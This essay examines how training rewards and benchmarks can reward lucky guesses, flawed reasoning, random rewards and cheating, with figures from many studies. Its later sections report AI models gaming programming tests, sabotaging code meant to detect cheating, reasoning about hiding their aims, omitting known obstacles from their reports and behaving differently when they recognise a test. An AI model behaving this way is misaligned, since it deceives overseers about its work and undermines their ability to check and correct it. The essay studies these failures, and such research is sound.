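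Training can turn this small difference into a habit. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, guessing the right date once by luck, guessing wrong five times and saying twice that it doesn't know. Under the GRPO formula, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other answers gets −0.38. The six guesses average +0.13, compared with −0.38 for the abstentions, so training makes guessing more common and abstaining rarer. The formula also gives rarer successes a larger advantage, whether they come from skill or luck. A correct answer in a group with three correct ones got only +1.29.

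Tests of finished models encourage the same habit. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. In four of the ten, the grader is a language model, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. They conclude that adding more tests for invented facts won't help much, because a model that admits ignorance would still fall behind on all the other tests.

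*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports that rewarding a model based only on whether its answer is right often damages its *calibration*, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Such training can also make the model answer wrongly more often in subjects outside the training tasks.

### Putting a price on errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0, and the average score for answering becomes

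*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.

Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are each best under some unstated penalty, so nobody can say which is better overall. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, not just in specialised ones.

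Damani and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence, *q*, along with its answer. Their reward starts from the usual 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between *q* and that number. A model with a 25% chance of being right does best by stating 25%. Its average reward is then about 0.06, compared with −0.5 if it claims certainty. They found that training this way improved accuracy and calibration.

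Neither method removes rewards for lucky answers. A model that states a confidence of 25% and happens to be right gets a reward of 0.44, while one that is wrong at the same confidence loses 0.06, so training still reinforces the lucky answer. A penalty also doesn't correct confidence based on the wrong evidence. The x-ray model that recognised where its images came from could have been highly confident and usually right on the developers' own test.

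### How often recent models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest guessing rates, at 4% and 11%. Other leading models guessed far more often. The firm measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

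Developers can evidently bring the rate down. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in the first results but a rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since dropped questions that had become too easy, so the older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable.

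These rates count wrong answers that the model could have withheld. They don't count lucky hits, which go into the accuracy score with everything else the model gets right. Here are two invented models, each facing 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right because it knows | 500 | 600 |
| Right by luck | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong | 300 | 300 |
| Not attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
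| Hallucination rate | 75% | 75% |

A gets the same published scores as B, even though one in six of A's correct answers is a fluke. Asking each question several times in different words would help tell them apart, since a model that is guessing will often change its answer.

The firm's scoring does discourage guessing. Its net score gives a point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different rule for the firm's main index, in which accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, a little algebra shows that an extra answer raises the index only if its chance of being right is above

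1 ÷ (2(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*))

A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% should answer only when it is more than 77% confident, because below that threshold abstaining gives a better expected score. With a hallucination rate of 10%, the threshold would be 59%. The rule is therefore strictest for the models that guess most. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the question, but this test does not.

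### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer by luck after pages of working. It may make two mistakes that cancel out, or test a formula on a few easy numbers and assume that it always holds. A grader that checks only the final answer will reward the model in both cases.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often models reached the right answers to school-level word problems through faulty reasoning. They compared *outcome-based* training, which grades only the final answer, with *process-based* training, which grades the steps. The two produced similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome-based training needed far less human labelling. But getting sound steps required either step-by-step grading or a reward model that imitated it. Compared with the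 best earlier result, their best system cut the share of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, it cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

On harder problems, correct answers can come with flawed reasoning much more often. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on olympiad-level inequality problems, recast so that each had a short final answer that was easy to check. Other models then checked the working for gaps in logic, unjustified approximations, arithmetic slips and conclusions drawn from a few special cases. One model's score fell by 65.5 percentage points when the steps had to be right too. OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, scored under 10% by this standard. These models are now well out of date, but the results show that a correct final answer can reveal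 very little about the reasoning behind it.

Inequality problems may be an extreme case of tasks where a poor method earns reward, because trying a few numbers often suggests the right answer without proving it.

It doesn't follow that grading by outcome teaches bad reasoning. Let *c* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and *β* the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is *cα* + (1 − *c*)*β*, so attempts of each kind differ from the average by

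sound reasoning: +(1 − *c*)(*α* − *β*)

faulty reasoning: −*c*(*α* − *β*)

If sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, training favours it on average, even though the grader never checks the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

The result is reassuring about the direction of training but not about individual rewards. Suppose *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.3. If half the attempts are sound, a quarter of the rewards go to faulty reasoning. If only 5% are sound, as on a very hard problem, 86% of the rewards do. Averages also hide differences among faulty methods. A shortcut that works nearly every time on the training problems will get almost as much support as sound reasoning, and more if the model can carry it out correctly more easily.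 This happened to the small models that learned to follow hints in arithmetic.

### What grading each step costs

Grading each step lets the trainer withhold the reward from a lucky answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used step grading to choose the best of many attempted solutions to competition problems. A reward model trained on step-by-step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. But people had to judge about 800,000 steps to produce the labels.

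A reward model can do the grading, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek (2025) tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when training R1 but abandoned the approach. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, and they expected a learned step grader to lead to reward hacking. They mostly used simple rules that check the final answer.

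Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, object in principle to using one language model's output to support another's claims. When an AI agent calls a second model to assess a risk, the software typically records the reply as an observation, like a database reading. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to Gettier's cases because the claim is treated as better supported without any new connection to the facts. They argue that a better second model wouldn't fix the problem.

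That last step seems too strong. Whether a grader's verdict tracks the truth depends on how it would have judged a different answer, and researchers can test this by giving it solutions with known errors. Lewis similarly argued that a person can see with a prosthetic eye as long as it responds in the right way, whatever its parts are. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is stronger when both models have the same blind spots, because the second will then miss the same mistakes as the first.

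In mathematics, formal languages such as Lean can check every step of a proof without relying on a model's judgement, so a proof can't pass by containing two errors that cancel out. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Few tasks outside mathematics and software allow this kind of check.

Step-by-step grading has another limit, because the written steps may not be what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, a step grader would have read an apparently sound argument for an answer that came from the hint.

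### Right actions, wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* measures a similar mismatch in engineering. In one experiment, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among twelve instructions to a compiler, the software that turns source code into something a processor can run, and predicted why each change would help. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements 41% of the time. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least 31% of attempts succeeded with a wrong explanation, which is at least 43% of the successes.

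In one case, the model predicted that its change would reduce *cache misses*, which occur when the processor doesn't find data in its fast memory and has to fetch it from elsewhere. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

The paper calls such successes epistemic luck. Borrowing Sosa's comparison with an archer, it concludes that the model hit the target, but not through skill. Yet the paper also suggests that the model's changes worked because its training text contained decades of good advice about compilers, which is evidence against luck. A person who follows good advice for a bad reason isn't right by luck in the way a stopped clock is, because the advice would also work on the next program. The wrong explanation shows that the model doesn't understand why its changes worked, but it doesn't show that they worked by chance.

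The difference between good explanations and good actions is clearer in the second experiment, where the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network and could see directly how well the training was going. There, 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped. So a trainer who rewarded explanations would not necessarily get better actions. The paper reports an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points in its explanation scores, which measure only whether the predicted measurement changed, not whether the stated cause was the real one. It also tested a finished model rather than training one, so its results don't show which habits a reward would have strengthened.

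### When random rewards raise the score

In all the cases so far, the reward at least depends on the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tried removing that dependence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and tested it on a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in score (percentage points) |
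|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| a particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| nothing, since the reward was random | 21.4 |

A random reward fails every test in this comparison of causal routes, because it doesn't depend on the answer and goes to a correct one only by luck. It still produced almost three-quarters of the gain.

Random rewards can push training in a consistent direction even though every answer has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues traced this to *clipping*, a limit in the algorithm that stops training from changing a word's probability too much at once. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the limit applies, while a word with a probability of 0.85 would have a ceiling of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely words but not for likely ones, so random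 rewards end up strengthening whatever the model already tends to do.

One such tendency in this model was to reason by writing computer code without running it. This habit was correlated with correct answers, and training raised its frequency from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. The same rewards often did nothing for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, which lacked that useful habit. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

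Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that several papers, including this one, had underestimated how well the models did before training. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it did so for none of the problems published after its release. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

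Memorised problems may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping mainly makes a model's answers less varied, which isn't enough to improve them, and proposed an explanation of how spurious rewards could help even on problems the model hasn't seen. But the results on the new arithmetic problems suggest that a reward can bring out abilities a model already has without tracking anything. Teaching the model something new seems to require a reward that depends on the right answer.

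Random rewards are therefore a useful control. Developers who report that a reward improved a model can repeat the training with a random reward and see how much of the improvement remains. This tests for counterfactual dependence across the whole training run, and without it a higher score doesn't show that the reward measured anything.

### Tests passed without the task being done

A reward that is correct by luck can still go to a useful result. But on software tasks, models have also learned to get rewards for work they haven't done. The self-grading experiment left models a way to do this, and developers have found other ways in the environments they use to train their products.

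The best-documented case comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They used invented documents or instructions to teach a pretrained model that some programming tests could be passed without solving the problem. Then they trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew had this weakness. As they expected, the model learned to exploit the tests.

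As the model learned to exploit the tests, it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, which the researchers hadn't expected. When they asked it to help with a project to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear safe while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training in conversation made it behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

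In some runs, the researchers tried a remedy that changed only the instructions, telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The false rewards were just as common as before, so their falsity can't fully explain the damage. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the sort of system that does harmful things, and that permission to exploit the tests breaks this association. If so, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the behaviour that earned it.

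The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. The researchers supplied the idea of cheating and selected tasks that allowed it, although the tasks came from real training. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked as remedies.

### Recent reports from developers

The newest reports are mixed. In October 2026, Google said that Gemini 4 Carbon takes fewer shortcuts and exploits fewer loopholes, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

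Such omissions matter when work is graded from a report. If a missing file stopped the model from finishing and the report doesn't mention it, the work looks complete and may earn a full reward. The same commentator, thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader.

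OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test may avoid shortcuts there and still take them in ordinary work, so a low rate of cheating in a developer's tests is now weaker evidence that the model rarely cheats elsewhere.
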